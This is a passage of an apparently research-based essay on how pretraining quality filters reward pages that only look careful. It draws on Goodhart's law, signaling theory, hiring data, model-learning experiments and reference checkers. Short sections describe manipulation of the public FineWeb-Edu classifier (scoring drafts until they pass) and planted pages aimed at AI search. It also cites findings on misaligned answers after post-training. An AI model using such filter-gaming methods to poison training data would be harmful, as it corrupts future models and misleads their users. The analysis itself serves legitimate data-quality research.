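| Extremal | The proxy and the goal are related differently at extreme scores | Generated pages stuffed with citations take the top places |
| Causal | The person who uses the proxy acts on it or on its causes | A builder rewrites weak pages in an encyclopedic style |
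| Adversarial | Someone with different goals responds to the proxy | A publisher adds invented references to get a page accepted |

Manheim and Garrabrant say the regressional effect "cannot be avoided", but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four to beat, using Bayes' rule. Here, that means multiplying each score by the fraction in the formula to get a fair estimate of the page's substance. But multiplying every page's score by the same number doesn't change their order, so a filter that keeps the top tenth would keep the same pages. The correction changes the selection only if the builder knows that display varies more among some kinds of pages than others. If it varies more among product reviews than among lecture notes, for instance, she could discount the reviews' scores more heavily.

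Assuming a normal distribution may also make the filter look better than it is, because extreme amounts of display are very rare under that distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the damage depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful.

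Machine-written pages could easily produce such gaps, since adding forty references is no harder for a program than adding four. In the earlier case where substance and display vary equally, suppose that one page in a hundred comes from a generator that adds 10 points of display and no substance. A builder who keeps the top tenth still gets an average substance of about 1.15. One who keeps only the top hundredth gets almost only the generator's pages, which have no more substance than a random sample. If those pages were worse than average, using no filter would have been better.

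Independence may be a generous assumption too. A writer with one afternoon can spend it on checking claims or on making the page look thorough, so pages with more display might tend to have less substance. If this tendency is strong enough, a higher score predicts a worse page even with normal distributions. (In the formula's terms, the covariance of *S* and *D* has to be below −var(*S*).)

### Why a marker stops being informative

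None of this explains how the share of careless pages with markers would rise from 10% to 60%. An economist would look at how much effort it takes to add the markers.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, argues that a signal can keep separating people only if it costs the less able more. In his example, an employer can't tell workers who produce 1 unit each from workers who produce 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but *y* units of it cost the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, in money and effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else.

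Meeting the education requirement *y\** raises a worker's pay by 1. This is worthwhile for the less productive workers only if *y\** is below 1, and for the more productive ones only if it is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, and the employer's belief about education is right. If education cost both groups *y*/2, no requirement would separate them, because everyone would meet one below 2 and nobody would meet one above 2.

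A citation used to be a little like this. Someone who had read the trials could cite them in a minute, but someone who hadn't read them had to find a suitable one or make up a convincing fake. Making up a fake with a language model takes almost no effort, so a careful writer, who still has to read the paper, may now do more work for a citation than a careless writer does.

Spence's employers also see how well people work after hiring them, and change what they pay for accordingly. A corpus builder can train a model on the selected pages and test it, but she learns little from this about whether any particular page deserved its score for caution.

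In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) ask what rule someone should publish if people will change themselves to satisfy it. A player called Jury announces a classifier. Another, called Contestant, can then alter his input, and will do so if being accepted is worth more to him than the effort or money the change requires. Jury wants to judge the original input. Their example is school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but once a school counts books, parents can buy ones that nobody reads.

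For costs like the price of books, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that comes close to the best possible classifier. It allows for gaming in advance. In the simplest case, it raises the requirement by as many books as a family would be willing to buy. They also tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Some features are hard for a spammer to change. For example, a review meant to spread a malicious link has to include the link. Even with little gaming and only a rough estimate of how hard features were to change, the method beat a standard classifier.

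Raising the requirement would work badly for web pages, though. In the model, everyone knows the rule, so a good student's parents buy the extra books too. But a blogger who has never heard of the filter won't pad five good references to eight, so a higher threshold would exclude her and admit the publisher who padded. And if any change is easy enough to be worth making, the method fails, because every contestant can copy whatever the classifier accepts.

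People can also respond to a rule by really improving. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), they do so when improvement takes little effort, and fake it when improvement takes too much. Language models that can search may make both easier, since they speed up finding and reading a real trial as well as inventing one. Whether publishers would then do more checking or more faking is an empirical question.

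### What happened to job applications

The best measurements of a written signal losing its value come from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short online jobs, from January 2021 to July 2024. Workers sent 2.7 million applications, each with a price and a short written proposal. Before ChatGPT, they spent about a minute and a half on average reading a job post and writing the proposal.

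Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals on nine criteria, with most of the weight on how well the proposal was tailored to the job. A proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. The total score ranges from 0 to 18. Annotator models score web pages in a very similar way.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
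| Standard deviation of scores | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as one standard deviation more score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point | +1.7 percentage points | About 0 |

Proposals written with the site's own AI tool scored 11.88 on average, more than twice the old average. Among these, those that workers spent longer on scored lower. Time spent predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job with five stars, much as it had before. But employers can't see how long someone spent, and they could no longer infer it from the proposal.

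The last row of the table covers only hired workers, and just 1,659 of them in the later period, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. Galdin and Silbert also compared each worker's scores over time and found that they jumped when the site introduced its tool in April 2023, so a change in who was applying can't explain the rise.

Scores varied more than before, so the proposals did not all become alike. In the formula for *P*, this would be a rise in the variance of display. If all the extra variance were display, each point of score should be 59% less useful as a guide to substance. The weight that employers put on each point fell by 65%. These figures are probably close partly by luck, because the link between scores and five-star results weakened by more than the formula would predict.

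Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the market before ChatGPT, then simulated what would happen if written signals were removed completely. In this simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Experiments mostly support this. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright estimate in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026) that giving applicants and founders access to ChatGPT made employers and startup investors 4% to 9% less accurate at screening them. But accuracy improved for people from non-English-speaking countries, perhaps because their English had been hiding their ability. In the field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most, but this didn't get them more interviews because the improvement was mainly in standard passages that recruiters cared less about.

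The exception could apply to web pages too. A filter may give a low score to a page by a careful writer with poor English, and a language model could help her show the care she took.

Employers on Freelancer.com began to put less weight on tailored proposals soon after ChatGPT came out, and even less after April 2023. Galdin and Silbert's scoring rubric was fixed by design, so it kept giving machine-written proposals high scores. A training filter built in 2024 and still in use would likewise keep giving machine-written pages high scores.

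### Who would write for a training filter?

Workers on Freelancer.com knew that an employer would read their proposals, and they wanted the job. Publishers usually earn nothing when a page enters a training corpus, and most have presumably never heard of FineWeb-Edu. Few of them resemble the contestant in Hardt and colleagues' game, who knows the rule and wants to pass, so markers have to spread for other reasons.

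Search gives publishers the strongest reason to add these markers, and their pages end up in the crawls used for training data anyway. There is fairly good evidence that publishers respond to Google's guidance, even without a count of markers before and after it was issued.

AI search may add to this pressure. Many AI search systems use a dense retriever, a model that turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested several retrievers on pairs of passages, one written by a person and the other a Llama 2 rewrite with the same meaning.

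Retrievers' preference for machine-written text depended on training. On a set of scientific claims, an early version of a retriever called Contriever ranked the human version of the correct passage first for 27.7% of queries and the machine version first for 22.7%. After further training on MS MARCO, a dataset that most retriever developers use, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. All the retrievers trained on MS MARCO in the study ended up favouring machine-written text, including some that had favoured human text before. Xion and Nejdl, who ran the study, don't know why. Their tests gave little support to a popular explanation, that retrievers favour text a language model can easily predict.

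This may reward machine-written pages, and Xion and Nejdl also cite work in which retrievers favoured formal writing. Neither result concerns hedges or citations, and neither shows that publishers have noticed, so AI search is a much less certain source of pressure than Google's guidance.

Corpus builders also rewrite pages themselves. WRAP, a method from 2024, uses a language model to paraphrase web pages in several styles, including Wikipedia's. Nvidia rewrote lower-quality pages in a Wikipedia style for its Nemotron-CC corpus. Filters tend to score a page higher after such a rewrite.

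Manheim and Garrabrant would call the result metric manipulation, a form of causal Goodhart. Their example is a teacher who changes her students' grades. The term is a little unfair to the builders, who rewrite pages to get more clean text, not to raise the scores. Rewriting could even help a filter if a builder put every page into the same style before scoring, because display would vary less and, by the formula, the score would follow substance more closely. Rewriting only the weaker pages is riskier because it hides a difference in style that may have been a useful warning. It is unclear whether rewriting adds or removes hedges and citations, though the tea review lost a hedge.

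Model output can also return to the web and enter the next crawl. About a tenth of recently crawled English pages show signs of machine writing. Adding 100 careless pages with markers to the invented crawl of 1,000 would lower the share of careful pages in the corpus from 67% to 47%. This is a worst case, as many machine-written pages have no markers and some are careful. Dolezal and colleagues found no rise in false claims or fall in links, though their tests could have missed small changes.

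For this to become a loop, a filter that favours markers would have to make the next model write more of them, and that model's pages would have to pass the next filter more easily. Nobody seems to have measured either step. Naboulsi's experiment gives some reason to doubt the first step, at least for citations, because the habit of citing came mostly from post-training. If that is typical, the choice of pretraining pages may influence an assistant's citations less than the examples its developers write later.

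The evidence is weakest for deliberate manipulation. Someone who wants language models to repeat a claim does have a reason to write for the filter. FineWeb-Edu's classifier is public, so they could score drafts and revise them until they passed. Keeping a classifier secret is only a partial defence. Hardt and colleagues point out that people can often work out a classifier's rule from its decisions, and FineWeb-Edu publishes a score for each page it keeps.

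The planted pages that *GEOHunter* describes show that some people have a similar motive. But those pages target AI search, and no published case seems to involve someone adding hedges or references to get past a training filter. Such a page would look like any other careful page in the corpus, so the lack of known cases isn't strong evidence that nobody has tried.

### Will builders still need filters?

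The problem would shrink if builders stopped filtering, and they may eventually have good reason to. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) conclude in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that with enough computing power, "the best data filter is no data filter".

Researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter removed repetitive text or text that didn't seem to be English. The strictest, the recipe behind the DCLM corpus, kept 2.1% of the tokens. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times if that helped, and measured how well each model predicted three other collections of text. Small models predicted better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the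 five filtered versions.

When Mohri and colleagues added documents with the words in random order to the training data, the larger models predicted normal text slightly better than they did without them. Jumbled text can still be informative, because a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together. They suggest that a big enough model can keep what it learns from bad text separate from what it learns from good text, while a small one has to mix them.

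Mohri and colleagues project that training on their whole Common Crawl collection, 240 trillion tokens, would overtake training on a filtered version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The projection extrapolates a long way, from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. The filtered version is RefinedWeb, which uses rules about things like repetition, not a classifier like FineWeb-Edu's. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to stay important as long as computing power is scarce.

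Mohri and colleagues make an exception for text that is non-factual but looks "identical to high-quality data", which they say could still do harm. They don't think Common Crawl contains much of it. To check, they searched for documents related to exam questions and had a language model classify them. For questions on medical genetics, an average of 2.8 documents supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it, while 14.3 were on a related topic but did neither. A page like the hollow coffee answer would probably go in the last group. The collection also ends before 2023, so it contains little machine-written text, and they say it is unclear whether more would be harmful.

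In an appendix they work out when a filter helps a model give the right answer. Let *p* be the share of relevant training examples that give the right answer, and let *r* be the share of wrong examples that pass the filter divided by the share of right ones that do. After filtering, the model's probability of answering correctly is

*p / (p + (1 − p) × r)*

When *p* is 0.2, this comes to two-thirds if *r* is 0.1/0.8 and a quarter if *r* is 0.6/0.8. These are the same results as for the 1,000 pages, with "right" in place of "careful". The filter helps only if *r* is below 1, and it can't help much if *p* is already high. When *p* is 0.9, the better of these two filters raises the probability only to 0.99.

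The case against filtering is strongest for facts that most pages get right, such as the capital of France. It is weaker for careful reasoning, because careful pages may well be a minority, and nobody has measured their share. Leaving the crawl unfiltered would avoid favoring pages for looking careful, but careful pages would be no more common in the corpus than they are on the web.

Mohri and colleagues judged models mainly by how well they predicted web text and synthetic text, including FineWeb-Edu. A model can improve on that measure by learning where writers usually put "may" or "some experts disagree", even if the writers had no good reason to use those phrases.

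## What does a model learn from pages that only look careful?

If most writers hedge without good reason, a model trained on their pages may learn to hedge where hedging is customary rather than where the evidence is weak. No published study seems to have tested this by training models on corpora that differ only in whether markers of care, such as hedges, are justified. The closest experiments test how models learn from reliable, unreliable and useless text, and most use invented facts and fairly small models.

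### From the corpus to the model's own hedges

To predict the next word after "coffee", a model has to estimate how likely "may" is. If writers hedge weak claims and state well-supported ones plainly, what the model has learned about the evidence improves its prediction, so training strengthens the link between evidence and hedging. If writers hedge both alike, the evidence doesn't help, and the model predicts better by relying on the topic and the kind of page. When it writes answers, it will then hedge health claims because health pages hedge, unless post-training corrects the habit.

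A corpus with both kinds of page would fall in between. The careful writer in the earlier example hedged 80% of her weak claims and 10% of her strong ones, a ratio of 8. Suppose that hollow pages hedge 80% of all claims, that every page makes the same mix of claims, and that the model can't distinguish the two kinds of page. If two-thirds of the pages are careful, the corpus hedges 33% of strong claims and the ratio falls to 2.4. If only a quarter are careful, the ratio falls to 1.3, and there is little in the data to connect hedges with evidence.

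The evidence that real models do this is thin. It includes GPT-3's better answers after hedged prompts, and the finding by Xia and colleagues that examples of confidence talk influenced OLMo2-13B's stated confidence more than relevant examples did. The ratio behind that finding fell only from 0.78 to 0.75 when they left the stated confidence out of the calculation. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the method responds mainly to the request for a probability and much less to the probability the model gave.

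Some models can also report their confidence well when asked. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from different families on 100 trivia questions. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, stated confidence was higher for the right answer about 96% of the time in one model and 94% in the other. These figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight errors. On 100 claims from biographies, which are closer to ordinary prose, confidence differed only modestly between supported and contradicted claims. A model may therefore have a usable signal about its own accuracy that has little effect on where it hedges.

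### Learning more from text that looks reliable

Markers in training text could also affect which claims a model absorbs. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about these people, along with definitions linking aliases to people. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings, depending on whether the definition fitted the answers.

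In a second stage, the model trained only on new definitions, with no answers to check them against. Afterwards it did better on questions about the aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was greater in larger models.

The researchers then varied how often the tags were right. When a tag gave no information about whether a definition was right, the model ignored it. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied on them too much. It absorbed wrong definitions that carried the reliable tag more than right definitions that carried the unreliable tag, even though it had also trained on answers that contradicted the wrong definitions.

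*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested features that are closer to a citation than a random string is. The researchers wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people and fine-tuned Llama 2 on both versions. When one version read like a newspaper and the other like a novel, the model gave the newspaper version's facts the higher probability in 63.9% of tests. It favored correctly spelled versions over poorly spelled ones in 59.5%.

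In another experiment, each biography opened with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. For some of the people, most of the other biographies agreed with one group of newspapers. The model came to prefer that group's facts about other people too, including people for whom it had no other evidence.

Li and colleagues also eliminated the preference for newspaper style by adding biographies that supported both styles equally, and reversed it by adding biographies that supported the novels by nine to one. So a model might stop favouring claims with citations if those claims agreed with the rest of the corpus no more often than other claims did.

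But pages that copy each other agree even when they are wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could mislead a model this way. The hollow coffee answer poses a different problem. Most of it is true and agrees with thousands of other pages, so it would do little to stop the model from favouring pages that look like it.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest how a model might learn to separate true from false text. Truthful sources may share features, such as a formal style, that let a model treat them as one kind of writer. The researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open assistant, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions. On other, factually unrelated questions, truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according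 to human judges. On a second set of misconceptions, they rose from 54% to 59%, which is well within the margin of error.

To test where such a grouping comes from, they trained small models from scratch on equations from invented sources. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one. When some sources were truthful about all the operators, the model gave true answers for a truthful source even on an operator it had never seen that source use. When each source was truthful about different operators, the results showed no clear pattern, and the model tended to give false answers even for the most truthful source.

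The sources in this experiment had no style and were linked by being right about the same things. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether real models group sources by something that meaningful or by superficial features. If those features include citations and caveats, the grouping helps as long as the sources that have them are mostly careful, because a model can then apply a source's reliability to topics it hasn't seen that source write about. Once pages that only look careful have the same features, the model would group them with the careful sources. It would then learn their claims more strongly than those of a plain page, and when told to write carefully, it would partly imitate them.

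### Useless text and honest labels

Hollow pages could also reduce how much a model learns from useful ones. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, with each useful fact appearing 100 times. Adding seven times as much text about people from a pool of 100 million, few of whom came up twice, cut the amount of useful knowledge the models could store by a factor of 20. Even when each useful fact appeared 1,000 times, models trained with the added text stored about a quarter less useful knowledge than models trained without it stored after 100 appearances.

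Allen-Zhu and Li found that the extra text did no harm when it repeatedly described the same 1,000 people. Stock caveats are more like this repetitive text. A model that has learned "everyone's body is different" loses little by reading it again. Fabricated references could do more harm, because each is a new and nearly arbitrary combination of names, title and year. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test stock caveats or fabricated references.

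They reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 by putting a special token at the start of every useful biography, without telling the model what the token meant. None of the junk had the token, so it separated the useful text from the rest. A list of references could distinguish useful pages in the same way only as long as hollow pages lacked one.

Allen-Zhu and Li suggest using a page's domain name as the label. A domain name is harder to fake than a caveat, since a publisher can write anything on its own page but can't publish it at wikipedia.org. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with each page's address in front of the text did as well on nine tasks after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. Labels with a quality score or a topic made no noticeable difference, possibly because they come from text the model already reads, while the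 address adds new information.

Web addresses have drawbacks too. The reviews credited to invented reviewers at *Sports Illustrated* would have had a respected address. Users also don't normally start a question with a web address, so *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that leaves addresses out for the last 10% of training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of document from a short prompt, though they did better with long prompts. A model trained this way might need to read more of a hollow page before recognizing it.

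*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) compares models after further training on either junk posts or control posts from Twitter/X. It reports that the models trained on junk posts declined in cognitive abilities, and that the decline persisted after several attempts to repair it. But junk posts on social media rarely look careful, so the result is about poor text in general and doesn't estimate the effect of pages that only look careful.

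### Would later training fix it?

Post-training might override whatever a model learned from hollow pages. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward justified confidence and penalize confident errors. After training, the model was uncertain when it was wrong, rather than confident, and it was no less accurate. The paper's analysis suggests that the pretrained model already had the necessary signal, and that training mainly improved how it put that signal into words. If so, unearned hedges in the corpus might do little lasting damage. In Naboulsi's experiment, the habit of citing also came mostly from post-training.

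An ingrained habit can interfere with reinforcement learning, though. In the usual kind, a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A model that says it is 95% sure of nearly everything will hardly ever produce a lower figure for training to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this problem and adds a round of fine-tuning beforehand to broaden the range of figures the model gives. Developers can therefore remove this obstacle if they notice it.

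Differences from pretraining can also survive identical post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a model trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time after post-training, against 34% for one trained on the ordinary corpus, when both were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. The extra documents openly described the good behavior being tested, which is different from hedging. A page with an empty "may" doesn't describe any behavior, so its effect could be weaker.

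The same work also supports a more hopeful view, which is that a model could learn to recognize hollow pages as a type. A third model had read extra documents about badly behaved AI. After post-training, it was less misaligned than the model with the ordinary corpus. One explanation is that reading many examples of a behavior makes it easier for post-training to target. (The paper reports other ways of adding such documents that did cause a lasting increase in misalignment.)

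Something similar could happen with hollow pages. If a model could tell them from careful ones, it would learn separate ratios, 8 for one and 1 for the other, instead of a blend. Post-training would then only have to select the careful style, which might not take much data. Joshi and colleagues got the full improvement in truthfulness from a quarter of their training questions. Mohri and colleagues similarly suggest that large models keep good and bad text separate.

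The model needs some way to distinguish careful pages from imitations. Stock phrases and shopping links would be enough to identify the crudest imitations, but better ones have fewer of these. Whoever writes the post-training examples must also be able to recognize an answer that only looks careful, or the model will learn to produce answers like it.

### An experiment that would test it

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) offers a good template for testing what models learn from markers of careful reasoning. It trains models with between 3.5 million and 3 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, varying only the structure of the errors and keeping their frequency and format the same. A test of markers would keep the claims the same and vary only where the markers appear.

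Researchers could invent 20,000 herbal supplements and write trial reports for each. Half would have several large trials that agree, and half would have one small trial. Writers would then describe what each supplement does in articles. In the earned corpus, they would hedge 80% of the claims that rest on one small trial and 10% of the others. A program would make the unearned corpus by shuffling the hedges among articles about the same type of supplement. Weak and strong claims would then both have a hedge 45% of the time, but types of supplement that had more hedges before the shuffle would still have more. The two corpora would contain the same trials, claims and number of hedges. A third could shuffle only the citations, and a fourth could leave out all the markers.

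Each model would then write about supplements whose trial reports it had read but whose articles the researchers had held back. If the hypothesis is right, the first model would hedge weak claims much more often than strong ones, and the second would hedge both about equally. If the first model also hedged both equally, the task would be too hard to test the hypothesis. Small models have difficulty connecting facts across documents, so the researchers might have to put the trial reports in the prompt.

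Giving both models the same post-training would show whether post-training removes the difference between them. Training on corpora that mix hollow and careful articles would test whether models learn that hollow pages are a distinct type. In one corpus, all the hollow articles would come from a few named publishers, and in another they would come from the same publishers as the careful ones.

To see whether citations make claims sink in further, the researchers could add true and false claims about new supplements, some with citations and some without. They would have to be careful about how they scored the result. Suppose the true answer appears as often as nine different false ones put together. A model that merely copied these frequencies would give the true answer a probability of 50% and each false one less than 6%, so it would win every one-to-one comparison without any preference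 for truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* avoids this by adding up the false answers:

*share = P(true) / (P(true) + total P(false))*

The copying model scores 0.5, as it should. If citations made a model learn false claims more strongly, the share would be lower when the false claims had citations than when they didn't.

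## How could a scorer check for substance?

A program can look up a page's references, and a corpus builder can test whether a scorer responds to evidence or only to wording. The reference checks range from following a link to reading the cited work, and the simplest ones give little indication of whether the work matters. No current checker is accurate enough to justify discarding a page over one suspicious reference, because genuine references so outnumber fabricated ones that most flags would be false alarms. Testing the scorer takes fewer resources than checking references, and it also works for hedges and caveats.

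### Does the link work?

The cheapest check is to request the linked page and see whether anything comes back. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, did this for links in the answers of ten commercial models and research agents. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the links failed. Real pages disappear too, so they looked for each failed link in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved pages. Between 3% and 13% of all links had failed and had no saved copy, which suggests that the page never existed. (A real page that the archive never saved would look the same, so a few of these were probably genuine.)

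Many websites also block requests from programs. In a later experiment with three models, Rao and colleagues' free tool, urlhealth, couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links. When the team tried 600 such links in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. Academic publishers block programs especially often, so a scorer that treated every failed request as an invented link would penalize writers for citing journals.

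A builder would have to check whether links work using the page's original code, since text extraction often removes them. Even then, a working link may lead to a page unrelated to the claim.

### Does the work exist?

For a reference without a link, a program can search library catalogues and databases of papers. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 13 checkers on genuine and faulty references, mostly to machine-learning papers. Most of the faulty ones were real references that had been altered, for example by swapping the authors or changing a word or two of the title. Twelve of the checkers were language models working from memory, and the other only looked up DOIs. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each caught 91% of the faulty references, but Claude wrongly flagged 15% of the genuine ones and DeepSeek wrongly flagged 70%.

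With database access, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the faulty references instead of 84%, but it also wrongly flagged 48% of the genuine ones, up from 41%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, even though no database is complete.

Kim and colleagues then compared fixed rules for checking references against three databases. Flagging a reference when any of the three lacked its title wrongly flagged 73% of genuine references. Flagging it only when all three lacked the title reduced this to 5%, but caught only 25% of faulty references, because many of those have a real title with something else wrong. The team's own tool, bibtex-updater, also checks for contradictions such as a real title with the wrong authors. It caught 82% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine ones. The team developed the tool alongside the test, so they treat this result as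 an upper limit.

Tools that other people have released did worse in a small test from July 2026. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references from three documents, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 problems. Some errors occurred because a program misread a reference in a PDF before looking it up. References on web pages might be even harder to read correctly, because they follow no standard format.

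The checker in Naboulsi's experiment looked citations up in databases, then passed the unconfirmed ones to a language model that could search the web. Naboulsi labelled 150 citations by hand, from a sample chosen to include many fabrications. The checker caught 78.1% of the fabricated citations, and 78.1% of those it flagged as fabricated were. Database matches weren't reliable either, since Naboulsi agreed with only 12 of the 20 sampled citations that the databases had confirmed as real.

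The language model also became stricter during the run. It labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated and 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of citations was nearly the same, and the rate never came back down. Naboulsi couldn't establish why. Anyone who scores a corpus over several weeks should therefore rerun the checker on the same few hundred references from time to time.

### Why most flags would be wrong

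About half of the citations in Naboulsi's sample were fabricated, which makes a checker's flags look more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use. Suppose instead that 10 of 1,000 references are fabricated, which is within the range of estimates for papers from 2025. A checker that catches 78% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag about 8 fabricated references and 20 genuine ones. Only 28% of its flags are right. In general,

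*share of flags that are right = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))*

where *p* is the share of references that are fabricated, *r* is the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* is the share of genuine references it wrongly flags.

The 2% is an assumption, though a checker can come close to it under good conditions. Xu and colleagues had language models produce about 332,000 references, and half of them failed verification. They examined 400 of the failures by hand and found that 392 were invalid. If that proportion holds for all the failures, the checker wrongly rejected about 2% of the genuine references. 98% of its flags were right, but only because half of the references were bad. With one bad reference in a hundred, the same checker's flags would be right about a third of the time. These references were also easier to check because they were tidily formatted and the real ones were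 probably well known, since a model had remembered them.

The next table applies the formula to results from Kim and colleagues, again assuming that one reference in a hundred is fabricated.

| Checker | Faulty references caught | Genuine references flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 22% | 4% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 91% | 15% | 6% |
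| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 41% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1 with databases | 97% | 48% | 2% |
| bibtex-updater | 82% | 5% | 14% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 21% |

For the five tools that Badalova and Mayr tried, the last column would be about 2% at best. The bottom row shows a cheaper way to use a language model. Bibtex-updater settled 882 of the 1,119 references by itself and passed only the uncertain ones to Claude, which also gives Claude fewer chances to raise a false alarm. The result in that row, too, is an upper limit.

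An editor can open the flagged references and dismiss the false alarms, but nobody will do that for a web corpus. If a builder discarded every page with a flag, false alarms would remove the best-sourced pages most often. With a 2% false-alarm rate and independent errors, a page with no references is never flagged, a page with one genuine reference has a 2% chance of being flagged, and a page with 50 has a 64% chance.

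A scorer would be much safer if it acted only when a large share of a page's references failed the check. It would catch the worst pages but miss most of the others, if they resemble the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit, which usually had only one or two fabricated references. It could also wrongly flag a local historian's page if the sources are all missing from the databases, since false alarms on one page tend to have the same cause.

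### Does the work support the claim?

To check whether a cited work supports a claim, a scorer must have the work's text and judge what it says. This is slower than a catalogue search, and paywalls often prevent it. But unsupported claims are more common than the faults a catalogue search finds, at least in machine-written answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes earlier research by Wu and colleagues in which the cited sources didn't fully support 50% to 90% of the answers from seven models. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites an evaluation in which 51.5% of cited statements had full support. It also cites findings that people trust an answer more when it has more citations, whether or not the citations support it.

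Automatic judges disagree about how many citations are unsupported. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five judges on the same answers from research agents. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, and the three judges that give graded scores mostly flagged different citations.

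On 208 claims that people had labelled, GPT-4o caught 92% of the unsupported ones but rejected 54% of the supported ones. AttrScore-3B, a much smaller model, caught 54% of the unsupported claims and rejected 10% of the supported ones. These error rates evidently don't carry over from one collection to another, since several judges rejected at least half of the supported claims in this test but none rejected more than about 18% of the agents' citations.

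Unsupported citations may be common, so the base rate is less of a problem here. If 30% of a page's citations were unsupported (an assumed figure), 70% of AttrScore-3B's flags would be correct at the error rates above.

Goo and colleagues also propose a way to control how many unsupported citations get through. A builder collects *n* citations that people have judged unsupported, has the judge score each one for support, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position

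*k = (n + 1) × (1 − α)*, rounded up,

where *α* is the share of unsupported citations the builder is willing to miss. With 99 examples and an *α* of 0.1, it is the 90th score. Flagging everything at or below that score will catch an unsupported citation at least 90% of the time. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, and it holds only if new unsupported citations resemble the examples. Publishers who learned to write for the judge would break it.

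It is harder still to check whether a source bears on the page's conclusion. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) describes a competition in which programs must tell whether a source directly supports a claim, is overstated by it, is merely on the same topic, or is irrelevant. Such a program would probably catch the hollow coffee answer's misuse of Seal and colleagues, but not its citation of Killer and colleagues, which is accurate but irrelevant to its argument. To catch that one, a checker would have to work out what the page is arguing and whether the argument would change without the citation, and no tool described here has been shown to do that.

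### Do markers or substance move the score?

A builder can test how the scorer treats hedges, caveats and opposing views on pages written for the purpose, since no database records whether a caveat like "everyone's body is different" is useful. Each topic needs four versions: one with both substance and these markers, one with only substance, one with only markers, and one with neither.

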